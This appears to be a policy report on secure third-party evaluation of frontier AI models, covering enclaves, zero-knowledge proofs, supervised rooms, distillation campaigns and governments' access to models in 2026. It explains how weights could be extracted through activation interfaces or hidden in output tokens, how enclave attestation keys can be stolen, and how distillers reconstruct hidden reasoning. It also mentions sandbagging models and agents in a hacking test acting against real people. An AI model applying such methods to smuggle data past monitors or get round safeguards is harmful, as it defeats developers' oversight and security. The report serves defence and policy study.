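An evaluator who can set activations, as NNsight allows, could make x all zeros except for a single 1. Then y is one column of W. If W has 16,384 rows and columns, repeating this for every position reveals all 268 million weights and uses about 0.54 gigabytes of the allowance. The full 10 gigabytes would cover 18 such matrices, or about 0.5% of the model. An evaluator who can only read activations could collect 16,384 independent pairs of x and y and solve for W. This would use twice as much data, and rounding errors would make the answer less exact.

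If each test can reveal up to half a percent of the weights, one test won't give the evaluator a working model, but about 200 could reveal all the weights. The limit therefore has to cover the total across all of an evaluator's visits. Even then, the evaluator might copy some of the model's abilities through distillation, which doesn't require the weights.

The interface can reduce the risk by returning summaries. A probe that gives one two-byte score per token would produce 100 megabytes for the same 50-million-token attempt, while a single average score would take two bytes. Pass-or-fail results for 1,000 tasks fit into 125 bytes. In a footnote on keeping test questions secret from the host, Baker and colleagues suggest limiting the output to something this small. They also suggest stopping the evaluator's program from reading individual weights, which it might otherwise hide in what looked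 like ordinary scores.

Summaries make exploratory work harder because the evaluator has to decide what to calculate before seeing the data. To avoid this, *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* suggests having a language model do the audit inside a secure enclave. The auditing model could examine the secret material and release only the agreed findings, but both sides would have to trust it to do the job properly.

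### Supervised rooms

An evaluator that provides the computers can depend less on the host's honesty. Baker and colleagues describe a small cluster that both sides secure. The evaluator supplies, guards and operates the chips, so it has good reason to believe the results. The host controls the room. It blocks stray wires and radio signals, watches the operators and their screens, and checks people for storage devices as they leave. There is precedent for this kind of supervision, since nuclear inspectors have worked under escort for decades.

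Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, puts an auditing room inside the host's own data center. The room's main purpose is to check what the host's servers have been running, including whether the host secretly uses a model other than the one it submitted for testing. To check a single reply from the model, the system would work as follows:

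1. A device on the network cable calculates hashes of all the data entering and leaving the host's servers. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data change. The evaluator receives the hashes, while the host keeps the data.
2. Later, the evaluator chooses some of the hashes at random and sends its choice into the room over a one-way link.
3. The host supplies the matching data, which include the request, the reply and the settings needed to repeat the calculation.
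4. Three separate clusters check the data against the hashes and run the model again. The host trusts one cluster, the evaluator trusts another and a third party trusts the last.
5. The clusters check whether the work complied with the agreed rules, such as using only models on an approved list.
6. If the clusters agree, the room releases the same short result to both sides.

Neither side has to trust the other's chips, because a dishonest cluster cannot release a false result unless the other clusters produce the same one. It could still leak one bit each time it deliberately returned a mismatched result, so the two sides would have to limit the number of unexplained failures. The clusters must also reproduce the original calculation exactly. Different chips and software round numbers differently, so the host has to record details such as the chip type and the number of requests processed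 together.

The room could also run capability tests, since the design accepts any program that both sides approve. However, it protects the host's secrets better than the evaluator's. The host can watch the incoming link, so an evaluator who sent an unpublished software flaw through it would probably reveal the flaw to the host.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor, meant to keep both sides' data secret. It runs code that the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and uses a secret key built into the chip to sign a statement of what software the enclave has loaded. Each side can check this statement, a step known as attestation, to confirm what will happen to its data before sending it.

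In 2024 the non-profit OpenMined tried this with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe the test:

1. A researcher looked at invented stand-ins for the model and the test data, to see what form the real ones took.
2. The researcher wrote the evaluation code and submitted it with rules on what could go in and come out.
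3. Both organisations reviewed and signed the code, and could check the enclave's attestation.
4. The model and data went through encrypted channels to an enclave on Microsoft's cloud, which ran the test, sent the results to the researcher and shut down.

The process took 28 minutes. Moving the files and running the test took 71 seconds, and most of the rest went on agreeing what to run. The pilot used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset as stand-ins for secrets, so it tested the procedure more than the security. It also left the model's architecture visible to the researcher, which a company would not accept for its best model.

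*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) adds a way to connect the audit to later use. An enclave runs the evaluator's code and questions on the host's model, then publishes a signed record containing the score and hashes of the model, code and data. When someone later uses the model through another enclave, that enclave runs only if the model's hash matches the audited one. This would stop a host from quietly substituting a different model in that service, but not from running another one elsewhere.

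Their prototype was slow and expensive because it ran on ordinary processors instead of GPUs, the chips normally used for AI. It produced fewer than two tokens a second and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the cost of using an ordinary GPU. The model, Llama-3.1-8B, also had to be compressed to fit, and it scored 51% on a general knowledge test, compared with 59% for the uncompressed version. An evaluator trying to establish the most a model can do should not accept a compressed copy.

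Enclaves on GPUs are now much faster. Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that these enclaves could not combine several GPUs, which the largest models need. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports a test on eight GPUs with GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, ran the test on a service sold by Tinfoil, which published the report. The enclave made the model 6.7% slower in ordinary use and 33.4% slower when the evaluator was recording activations.

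Recording activations is slower because it prevents the software from using its normal shortcut, which is to store the whole sequence of GPU instructions for a token and replay it with one command. The code that copies out activations cannot run during a replay, so the computer has to send hundreds of separate instructions for each token, and the enclave encrypts this traffic. Recording is slow even without an enclave. In another set of timings, a run took 0.45 seconds normally, 1.57 seconds with recording, and 2.17 seconds with recording inside an enclave, nearly five times as long as the normal run. That is inconvenient for a long hacking test, but a state could tolerate the delay.

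In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced the first test of this kind to protect both a company's real model and an evaluator's real questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the evaluators were Singapore's AI Safety Institute and the research institute AVERI. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) says that the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the prompts. As described, the evaluators worked with prompts and responses, so this was black-box testing with better privacy.

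Adding internal access requires an interface inside the enclave that limits what comes out. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes one that would return analytical signals but never the weights. According to the paper, the enclave hardware is ready for production, but developers still have to build and test the interface.

Keeping the questions secret prevents a host from preparing answers to them, but a password-locked model would still underperform inside an enclave.

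### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, the host can run the model on its own servers and still convince the evaluator that an answer came from particular weights, without revealing them. It proves that it knows a secret w such that

C(x, w) = y

where C is the model's calculation, x is the question, w is the weights and y is the answer. A test of 400 hacking questions might work like this:

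1. The host publishes a commitment to its weights, a kind of fingerprint that it cannot later match with different weights.
2. The evaluator sends the 400 questions, and the host returns all the answers.
3. The evaluator chooses 100 answers at random and asks for proofs.
4. The host repeats those 100 calculations with software that produces the proofs.
5. The evaluator checks the proofs on its own computer.

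If the host had falsified eight of the 400 answers, the 100 the evaluator checked would have about a 90% chance of including at least one of them. Checking a sample is therefore often enough, provided the host gives all its answers before it learns which ones the evaluator will check.

Cankaya bases an estimate of proving time on zkLLM, a 2024 system that took 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. At that rate, 100 proofs would take about 22 GPU-hours. In zkLLM's tests, proving time grew roughly with the square root of the model's size. If this continues for much larger models, 100 proofs for a model with 1.3 trillion weights would take about 220 GPU-hours, which a state could easily afford.

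Long tasks would take much longer to prove. At the same speed per token, a single GPU would need about 227 days to prove one 50-million-token hacking attempt by the smaller model, and more than six years for the larger one. Faster hardware and software should reduce these times. The evaluator could also ask for proofs of only some parts of the attempt.

There are further drawbacks:

- The host has to read the questions in order to answer them, so this method does not protect secret test tasks.
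- Standard proofs reveal the model's architecture, such as its number of layers.
- Proof systems work with whole numbers, while AI chips use rounded decimals, so the proved calculation differs slightly from the one the host normally runs.
- A proof shows that the answer came from the committed weights, but the host may have committed to a sandbagging model or kept a better one back.

### A jointly verified data center

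Two states could also build a place for testing that both have inspected. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in July 2025, propose combining simple verification devices in each state's data centers with one mutually verified data center that can process secrets from both sides. The buildings, chips and software would be open to inspection, while the content of the tests stayed secret. An evaluation might run as follows:

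1. Engineers from both states inspect the center and approve its software.
2. A verification device in the host's own data center records a hash of the model in use there.
3. The host sends the encrypted weights to the joint center, which checks them against the hash.
4. The evaluator sends its encrypted test tasks and analysis code.
5. The center runs the tests, releases the agreed results and erases everything else.

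To prove that it had erased the data, the center could fill its memory with random numbers and let inspectors check samples. Cankaya estimates that this takes tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for their disks.

The evaluator could use gradients, activations and fine-tuning without showing the host its tasks. But the host would have to send its encrypted weights to a building it does not control. For this reason, Cankaya prefers auditing rooms inside each of the host's facilities, though he acknowledges that more rooms mean more places where information could leak. One joint center would be easier to guard, but a single breach there could expose both states' best models.

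### What a hostile state could do

Companies and friendly governments can rely on enclaves if they trust the chip makers, but a rival state has stronger reasons for doubt. If the enclave is in the host's data center, the host can open the machine and, if it breaks the protection, read the test tasks or falsify the activations. Moving the machine to the evaluator's country gives the evaluator the same opportunity to steal the weights. The 2024 pilot used NVIDIA and Microsoft services to check the attestation, and the 2026 pilot ran on Google's cloud. A Chinese evaluator testing an American model would have little reason to trust either arrangement.

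Enclaves are vulnerable to physical attacks. Schnabl and colleagues cite a 2025 attack by De Meulemeester and colleagues that uses memory aliasing. The attacker makes two memory addresses lead to the same physical location, then uses one address to reach data the enclave stores at the other. In the worst case, the attacker obtains the secret key that signs attestations. A host with that key could run any software on an ordinary computer and sign a statement that a genuine enclave had produced the results.

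Baker and colleagues found the security record of such chips mixed at best. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security chip that had a high security certification. In 2024 Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities across its own and AMD's enclaves and related security features. Manufacturers can fix some flaws with software updates, but hardware flaws usually require a new chip. Replacing 4 million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

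Running the same audit on several makers' enclaves makes a forged result easier to notice, because it won't match the results from the other enclaves. But each enclave holds a copy of the weights and the questions, so a flaw in any one of them could leak both. In Cankaya's auditing room, the clusters are also cut off from the outside, so a compromised cluster would still have to get the information past the host's guards.

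Checking the chips themselves is very hard. Cankaya describes an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by altering only the chemical treatment of its silicon. Because they added no components and left the layout unchanged, the sabotage was nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The difficulty of checking chips is also the main obstacle to a joint data center, which would need AI chips far more complex than those.

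### How ready are these methods?

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2024 report for MIRI, Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions of enclave-based evaluation to be available soon. The 2026 tests have largely confirmed this. They also warned that existing AI chips might not be secure against a well-resourced state, and concluded that most of the verification methods they examined needed years of research. MIRI's March 2026 *Summary* of the report repeats the warning about chips.

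In 2025, Baker and colleagues judged that the security features of current and next-generation AI chips were unlikely to be robust. They thought separate verification devices were more promising, because their makers could put security ahead of speed, but expected that these could also be evaded until substantial research is done. Harack and colleagues concluded that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on what data centers compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort.

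Progress in 2026 has mostly been in speed and convenience. An enclave can now hold a very large model and let an evaluator record its activations, and a company has used one to protect a commercial model. None of these tests involved a government trying to break into the machine. Cankaya's design is meant to withstand such an attack and could in principle use existing components, but nobody has yet built and attacked the complete system.

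If two rivals wanted to begin testing soon, a supervised room would probably be their best choice. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often substitute for missing technology, and guards, searches and shielded rooms already exist. The evaluator could bring its own computers and keep its tasks on them, while the host checked everything that left the room. The host would still have to load its weights onto the evaluator's computers, and afterwards it would probably want to keep or destroy every part that could store data.

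## How much of a model could an evaluator carry away?

Guards and shielded rooms can keep the weights in the building, but an evaluator always leaves with some results, because the test would be pointless otherwise. What else a foreign evaluator could take depends on its access.

| Access | What the evaluator could take | What its state could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers, and prompts that get past its refusals | Train another model on the answers |
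| Grey-box | Token probabilities or some activations as well | Train more efficiently and work out parts of the design |
| De facto white-box | Results of probes and fine-tuning, and fragments of the weights if the output limits are loose | Learn how to remove the safeguards |
| White-box | The whole model | Run it, retrain it or pass it on |
| Outside-the-box | Training methods, data sources and details of safeguards | Improve its own models |

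In 2026, US companies have complained most about the loss that may look smallest, the model's answers, because Chinese competitors have allegedly collected millions of them.

### How distillation works

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. A competitor can do the same without permission by sending the teacher many questions and fine-tuning the student on the answers. The training is the same as fine-tuning on demonstrations, except that the teacher writes them.

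Competitors can collect tasks and grades from a model as well as answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), some labs use the teacher model to generate tens of thousands of tasks, then train the student model on them by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, had Anthropic's model Claude grade answers against a set of criteria so that the grades could serve as rewards.

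Written reasoning usually teaches a student model more than a final answer does. If the answer to a maths problem is a single number, the student learns the number but little about how to find it. A 2,000-token solution gives the student 2,000 predictions to correct, each based on the steps before it. Worked solutions also unlocked the password-locked models much faster than multiple-choice answers did.

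In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned an open model with 32 billion weights on just 1,000 questions, each paired with reasoning written by a Google model. This roughly doubled its score on a difficult mathematics exam. The open model probably had much of the necessary knowledge already, and the examples taught it to reason at length.

Many companies now show users only a summary of a model's reasoning. DeepSeek tried to get round this by asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. The reconstruction may differ from what the model originally wrote, but it can still be useful for training.

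Log-probabilities make each token more informative. If p_i is the teacher's probability for token i and q_i is the student's, the student can minimise

loss = −Σ_i p_i log q_i

If the teacher gives one token a probability of 0.6 and another 0.3, its text contains only the token the software drew, while the probabilities give the student information about both.

The student's developer doesn't get the teacher's weights, so it still needs a good model to start from and the chips to train it. The student improves mainly on the kinds of question it has practised. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House's science and technology office, wrote in April 2026 that distillers cannot reproduce the full capabilities of US models, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). They can still sell similar models more cheaply.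 A student can learn how to find software flaws without learning when to refuse, and Anthropic warns that copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

### The campaigns of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access in China, and it said the labs bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of other customers. Anthropic also reported that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

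OpenAI made a similar complaint the same month in a letter to a congressional committee. The letter, quoted by Defense One (2026), described evidence of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models" from several US companies. Just Security reports that three US developers disclosed such attacks in February. The third was Google, whose threat intelligence team described more than 100,000 prompts meant to extract its Gemini models' reasoning.

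The campaigns grew. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July to the Chinese company Alibaba. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts had nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 850 per account. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

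In April a US House committee advanced a bill to create a public list of distillers and authorise sanctions against them, and the White House issued a memorandum the next day, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The memorandum committed the government to little more than sharing information with companies and exploring penalties. In September the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) and wrote that the Chinese government was probably aware of what the companies were doing.

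In November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced US chips in overseas data centers. Distillers need these chips for training. An unnamed source told The Business Times that better safeguards against distillation had already helped delay the next large model from Z.AI, one of the six companies (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). If so, distillation was useful to Z.AI and safeguards can hinder it.

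China's commerce ministry calls the accusations groundless in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It describes distillation as common practice, points out that some US companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatens countermeasures.

In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale, according to Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* quotes a Moonshot employee, Randy Xia, who disputed this by pointing out that Fable came out on 1 July and Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 15 July. He joked that distilling, training and releasing a leading model in 15 days would be a world record.

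That is a good reply to the claim that Moonshot built K3 from Fable's outputs. It is a weaker reply to the claim that Moonshot used some of those outputs in the last stage of training, because fine-tuning can be quick and MiniMax needed only a day to redirect its requests. Researchers interviewed in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed to the lack of evidence.

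The US agencies' account also has inconsistent dates. They write that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Either the period is wrong or DeepSeek used those two models for later versions.

Anthropic competes with the labs it accuses and supports the chip restrictions that its findings help justify. It named the kinds of evidence it used, such as network addresses and payment patterns, but did not publish the records. Even so, three companies reported similar activity, and China's commerce ministry defends the practice. Large-scale distillation almost certainly took place, but it is much less clear how much it contributed to any particular Chinese model.

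### Would an evaluation add much?

A foreign evaluator could secretly save a model's answers and pass them to its own country's labs. The table compares the campaigns with three tests of different sizes to help readers judge how much this would matter.

| Activity | Exchanges |
|---|---|
| 1,000 questions, ten answers each | 10,000 |
| DeepSeek's campaign | Over 150,000 |
| 71 hacking exercises, five attempts each | About 180,000 |
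| 313 harmful requests, 10,000 answers each | 3.1 million |
| Moonshot's campaign | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax's campaign | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba's campaign | Over 151 million |

The hacking figure assumes 50 million tokens per attempt, as in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, and 100,000 tokens each time the scaffold calls the model. Most of those tokens are earlier text that the model rereads. If the model writes 1,000 new tokens per call, the whole test produces about 180 million tokens that a student model could learn from.

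An ordinary question test is therefore far smaller than any of the campaigns. The hacking test is about 1% the size of the three February campaigns combined, but slightly larger than DeepSeek's alone. The largest test in the table, which Angell and colleagues ran on open models to estimate rare outputs, is nearly as large as Moonshot's campaign. The number of exchanges is therefore not enough to distinguish a thorough evaluator from a small distiller.

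If a model is already on sale, how much an evaluator could carry away hardly matters, because a rival state can buy access anyway. Lawfare describes a gray market that sells American AI services to customers in mainland China. An evaluator's account capped at 200,000 exchanges would add about 0.1% to what Alibaba allegedly collected in three months, and the host would know who was using it.

An evaluator gains more from testing something the public cannot buy. If the host plans to release the model a month later, the evaluator's side gets at most a month's head start. If the host plans to keep the model for its own use, the evaluation may be that side's only way to get the model's outputs.

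A version without refusals is a more serious risk, because even a few of its answers could be dangerous. Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could use such a version to help with a cyberattack. Its answers could also serve as demonstrations for a rival's model. In the UK auditing game, a single hacking solution brought out the hacking ability that the sandbagging model Oak was hiding. That result does not show that one example can teach hacking to a model that lacks the ability, but a rival's model might well have abilities that its developers have not managed to bring out.

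Raw reasoning is valuable for the same reason. The *s1* experiment used only 1,000 examples, and a single evaluation could produce many times that number. A cap low enough to make the reasoning useless for distillation would probably make the evaluation useless too. Controlling whether the text can leave the room protects the host better.

### If the weights leak

A rival that steals the weights gets the model itself rather than the imperfect copy it would get through distillation. A trillion weights at one byte each fit on a memory card the size of a fingernail. Anyone who has the file can copy it at almost no cost and fine-tune the model to remove its refusals. Running the model does not require a large data center, since the 2026 enclave test ran a very large model on eight GPUs.

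The host cannot recall such a copy, update it or switch it off. If the host later discovers that the model can do something dangerous, it can withdraw its own service but not the stolen copy. The evaluator's government might also lose the file to another state or to criminals, so a host that hands over a full copy relies on the evaluator's security as well as its good faith.

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, define five levels of security by the attackers each should stop:

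- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professional hackers looking for easy targets.
- SL3: criminal gangs and insiders.
- SL4: routine operations by the states with the best hackers.
- SL5: the top-priority operations of those states.

For SL5, Nevo and colleagues imagined about 1,000 experts spending years on one operation with a budget of up to $1 billion. To keep such attackers out, a developer would have to hold few copies of the weights, isolate the network that stores them, physically limit how fast data can leave it, and let people use the model only through a narrow interface. Nevo and colleagues expected this to take years and to require help from government security agencies.

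A leading model would be a top-priority target for a rival state with or without an agreement on evaluations. If the host's security is only at SL3, that state may be able to steal the weights without sending inspectors, so refusing to admit them protects the weights less than it seems to. But an evaluation adds its own risks, because it brings foreign specialists close to the hardware and often requires a new interface or another copy of the model.

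A limit on outgoing data reduces these risks with little effect on a test that needs only text. At 10 kilobytes per second, 1 terabyte of weights would take more than three years to transfer out. The 180 million tokens from the hacking test come to about 0.7 gigabytes of text, or only 300 bytes per second over four weeks. The same limit would be much more restrictive for evaluators who need raw activations.

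Someone who took control of the server could still hide pieces of the weights in normal-looking answers. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry at most about 16.6 bits, so 180 million tokens could carry up to 370 megabytes, or 0.04% of the weights. The risk is greater for the host's public service, which produces far more text.

Inference verification makes this kind of smuggling harder. As in Cankaya's auditing room, trusted computers repeat a sample of the server's calculations, here with the same random numbers the server used to draw the tokens. An answer without hidden data should come out the same apart from small rounding differences, while one with hidden data will usually contain tokens the model would not have drawn. If the checks left a smuggler only a tenth of a bit per token, the same evaluation could leak about 2 megabytes. Somebody has to keep the evaluator's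 prompts for these checks, which is a drawback for the evaluator, so the records should stay in a place both sides control.

### What evaluators learn

Some of what an evaluator could carry away is too small for any output limit to stop. A prompt that gets past a model's safety filter may be one sentence long, and an evaluator could memorise it. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators could misuse such knowledge or leak it to adversaries, who could use it against the public version of the model. Evaluators who can see log-probabilities may also work out design details such as the model's hidden width.

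Evaluators who work with several companies can pass on practical knowledge without meaning to. An engineer who has seen what worked in one lab's scaffold would find it hard to forget when building another. This risk is difficult to avoid in a foreign evaluation, because the specialists best able to test a rival's model are likely to be people who build or study their own country's models.

The host can repair some of this damage. It can fix a weak filter once it knows about it, and an agreement could require evaluators to report the weaknesses they find. But once a rival learns that a particular training method works, the host can't take that knowledge back.

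In ordinary audits, companies rely on non-disclosure agreements, staff screening, temporary accounts and logs of who opened which file. A state cannot easily sue a rival government for breaking a non-disclosure agreement, but it can still decide what the inspectors see, give each one only the information their task requires, and have them read sensitive documents in a supervised room without taking copies. These restrictions also make it harder for anyone on the evaluator's side to put all the evidence together.

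### What the defences cost the evaluation

Companies have developed several defences against distillation, and most of them also make a model harder to test.

**Query caps.** A cap of 200,000 exchanges would be enough for the hacking test in the table but too low for the most thorough search for rare behaviour. If none of 200,000 random prompts produces a behaviour, the 95% upper limit on how often such prompts produce it is about one in 67,000, compared with one in a million for 3 million prompts. A low cap on tokens restricts testing more, because models need many tokens for long hacking tasks. A daily limit matters little if the evaluator has enough time. At 10,000 exchanges a day, the evaluator would reach 200,000 in 20 days.

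To detect distillation, Anthropic looks for large numbers of similar prompts that target one narrow ability. A capability test can look the same, so the host would have to read the prompts to tell them apart, and it would then know the test. The host could instead count the evaluator's exchanges and tokens without reading them. This would not detect an evaluator who distilled the model while staying below the cap, but the cap already limits how much that evaluator could take.

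**Hidden reasoning.** Hiding a model's reasoning makes its failures harder to interpret. The host could instead let evaluators read the reasoning on screens in a supervised room. Reading all 180 million tokens would take one person about 9,000 hours, so evaluators would also need to run their own search software in the room. This preserves most of the reasoning's value for the test and makes the reasoning very difficult to collect for training.

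**Altered outputs.** The NSA, CISA and the FBI advise US companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, so that the answers are less useful for training. If the host's software mistook an evaluator for a distiller, the evaluator would unknowingly receive worse answers than the model can give, and any failures would be even weaker evidence than usual that the model lacks an ability. A dishonest host could also degrade the answers on purpose and, if caught, blame its security software.

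The three agencies report that Chinese labs already check the quality of responses to detect such tampering. An evaluator could do the same by asking some of its questions through an ordinary public account and comparing the results. This works only for models on public sale and questions the public version will answer.

Adding noise to the log-probabilities gives limited protection. Boyle and colleagues tested several kinds of noise to hide a model's width. Independent noise began to fail once an attacker had repeated each query about 40 times and averaged the results. Multiplying the logits by random factors badly damaged the model's output and still did not hide the width. Their own method withstands averaging, but an honest evaluator can't remove its noise either, so every score based on those probabilities would contain an error of unknown size. None of these methods stops someone from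 distilling the model from its text output.

The host could therefore stop altering outputs for the evaluator's account and rely instead on generous caps, limits on outgoing data and a supervised room. These protect most of what the host has to lose without changing the model's answers. The evaluator would still have to take the host's word that the outputs were unaltered, unless the model ran on computers that the evaluator had checked.

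## What access have states and companies given foreign evaluators so far?

Britain has the fullest record of testing another country's most advanced models. It set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023, and the leading American companies have voluntarily let it test models before release. By December 2025, AISI had evaluated more than 30 models, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It shared most of the results only with companies and within government, so the public record is incomplete.

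### Britain's early tests

In April 2024 the UK and US institutes agreed to test models together and share access to them. AISI lists two joint tests from that year, first of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then of OpenAI's o1.

NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* says the institutes had access to o1 for "a limited period". They asked it questions, gave it tasks to complete with software tools, and had experts probe it by hand. These methods need only black-box access. The two institutes used different hacking tasks and got opposite results.

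| Institute | Tasks | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | 40 public challenges | 45% | 35% |
| UK | Apprentice-level tasks from a set of 47, of which 32 were private | 36% | 46% |

With only 40 tasks, the margin of error on a score of 45% is about 15 percentage points either way, so neither result is strong evidence of whether o1 was better at hacking than earlier models. The tested version also made mistakes when calling tools and formatting its output. The testers adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors, but NIST notes that a version better suited to tools might score higher, so the scores are lower bounds. The technical report, NIST (2024), warns against treating the findings as a judgement on whether the model was safe to release.

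Charnock and colleagues report that AISI and Apollo Research, another testing organisation, had access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for less than a week in 2025. They found that outside evaluators generally still got days of access instead of weeks, and were given information about the model that they often could not verify.

### Better black-box access

AISI has since received several of the additions that make black-box access more useful. In spring 2026, it tested pre-release snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 to see whether they would sabotage safety research. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI runs hacking tests with some safety filters disabled and with open internet access. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says outside evaluators may receive versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both.

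AISI has also attacked the internal monitors that AI companies use to watch their own models. This gave it access to part of the companies' safety systems, which a capability test would not normally require.

An evaluator may be unable to finish a test even when the company cooperates. AISI took six hours to develop a way past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. The Decoder reports that AISI could not check the final safeguards because the version it received had a configuration problem.

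### The export order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The order applied worldwide and included Anthropic's foreign employees. University of Surrey researchers write that the company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

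News reports later described the order as a block on releasing the models to foreign nationals, which is broadly right, although technically it required one company to get a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the order unprecedented because it treated access to a model as an export, as well as the model itself. A foreign evaluator would have needed a licence whether they wanted a copy of the weights or only wanted to send queries to a server in the United States.

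The order would therefore have covered AISI's staff, although AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the order also covered people defending computer networks in partner countries.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known software flaws, which it said other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, and the government had not published evidence to check its account against.

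The department lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", Fortune (2026) reported. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its safeguards and cooperate more closely with the US government, MeriTalk reports. An evaluator who had planned a 20-day test starting on Monday 15 June would have lost 12 working days.

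The government also asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at first, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that officials now had to approve which organisations received Anthropic's and OpenAI's most advanced models. The White House called the arrangement voluntary, which CNBC's sources disputed.

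### Mythos 5.1 and the September request

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting AISI test it first. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing. At about the same time, OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before release.

AISI lost black-box access to the model before release and to a version with fewer safeguards. It was never offered the weights. It could still use Fable 5.1, the version on general sale, like any other customer. Fable 5.1 has the same weights as Mythos 5.1, but with extra safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as hacking.

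It is unclear why Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI's pre-release testing. The company's announcement said the model was available only to a set of US organisations, but Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, notes that AISI could test Mythos 5 despite a similar restriction. Ticong adds that Anthropic had paused some outside hacking evaluations. Safety during testing may have been a factor, because AISI had recently disclosed that AI agents in one of its own hacking tests had acted against real people and organisations.

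Another possible reason emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026) writes in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed the report. A senior US official said that the government wanted to secure American systems before companies shared the models with partners, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model.

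Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied. It is unclear whether the company had already received the request when it launched Mythos 5.1 three weeks earlier. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) counts Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, as a second model that Anthropic kept from AISI, but neither company confirmed this.

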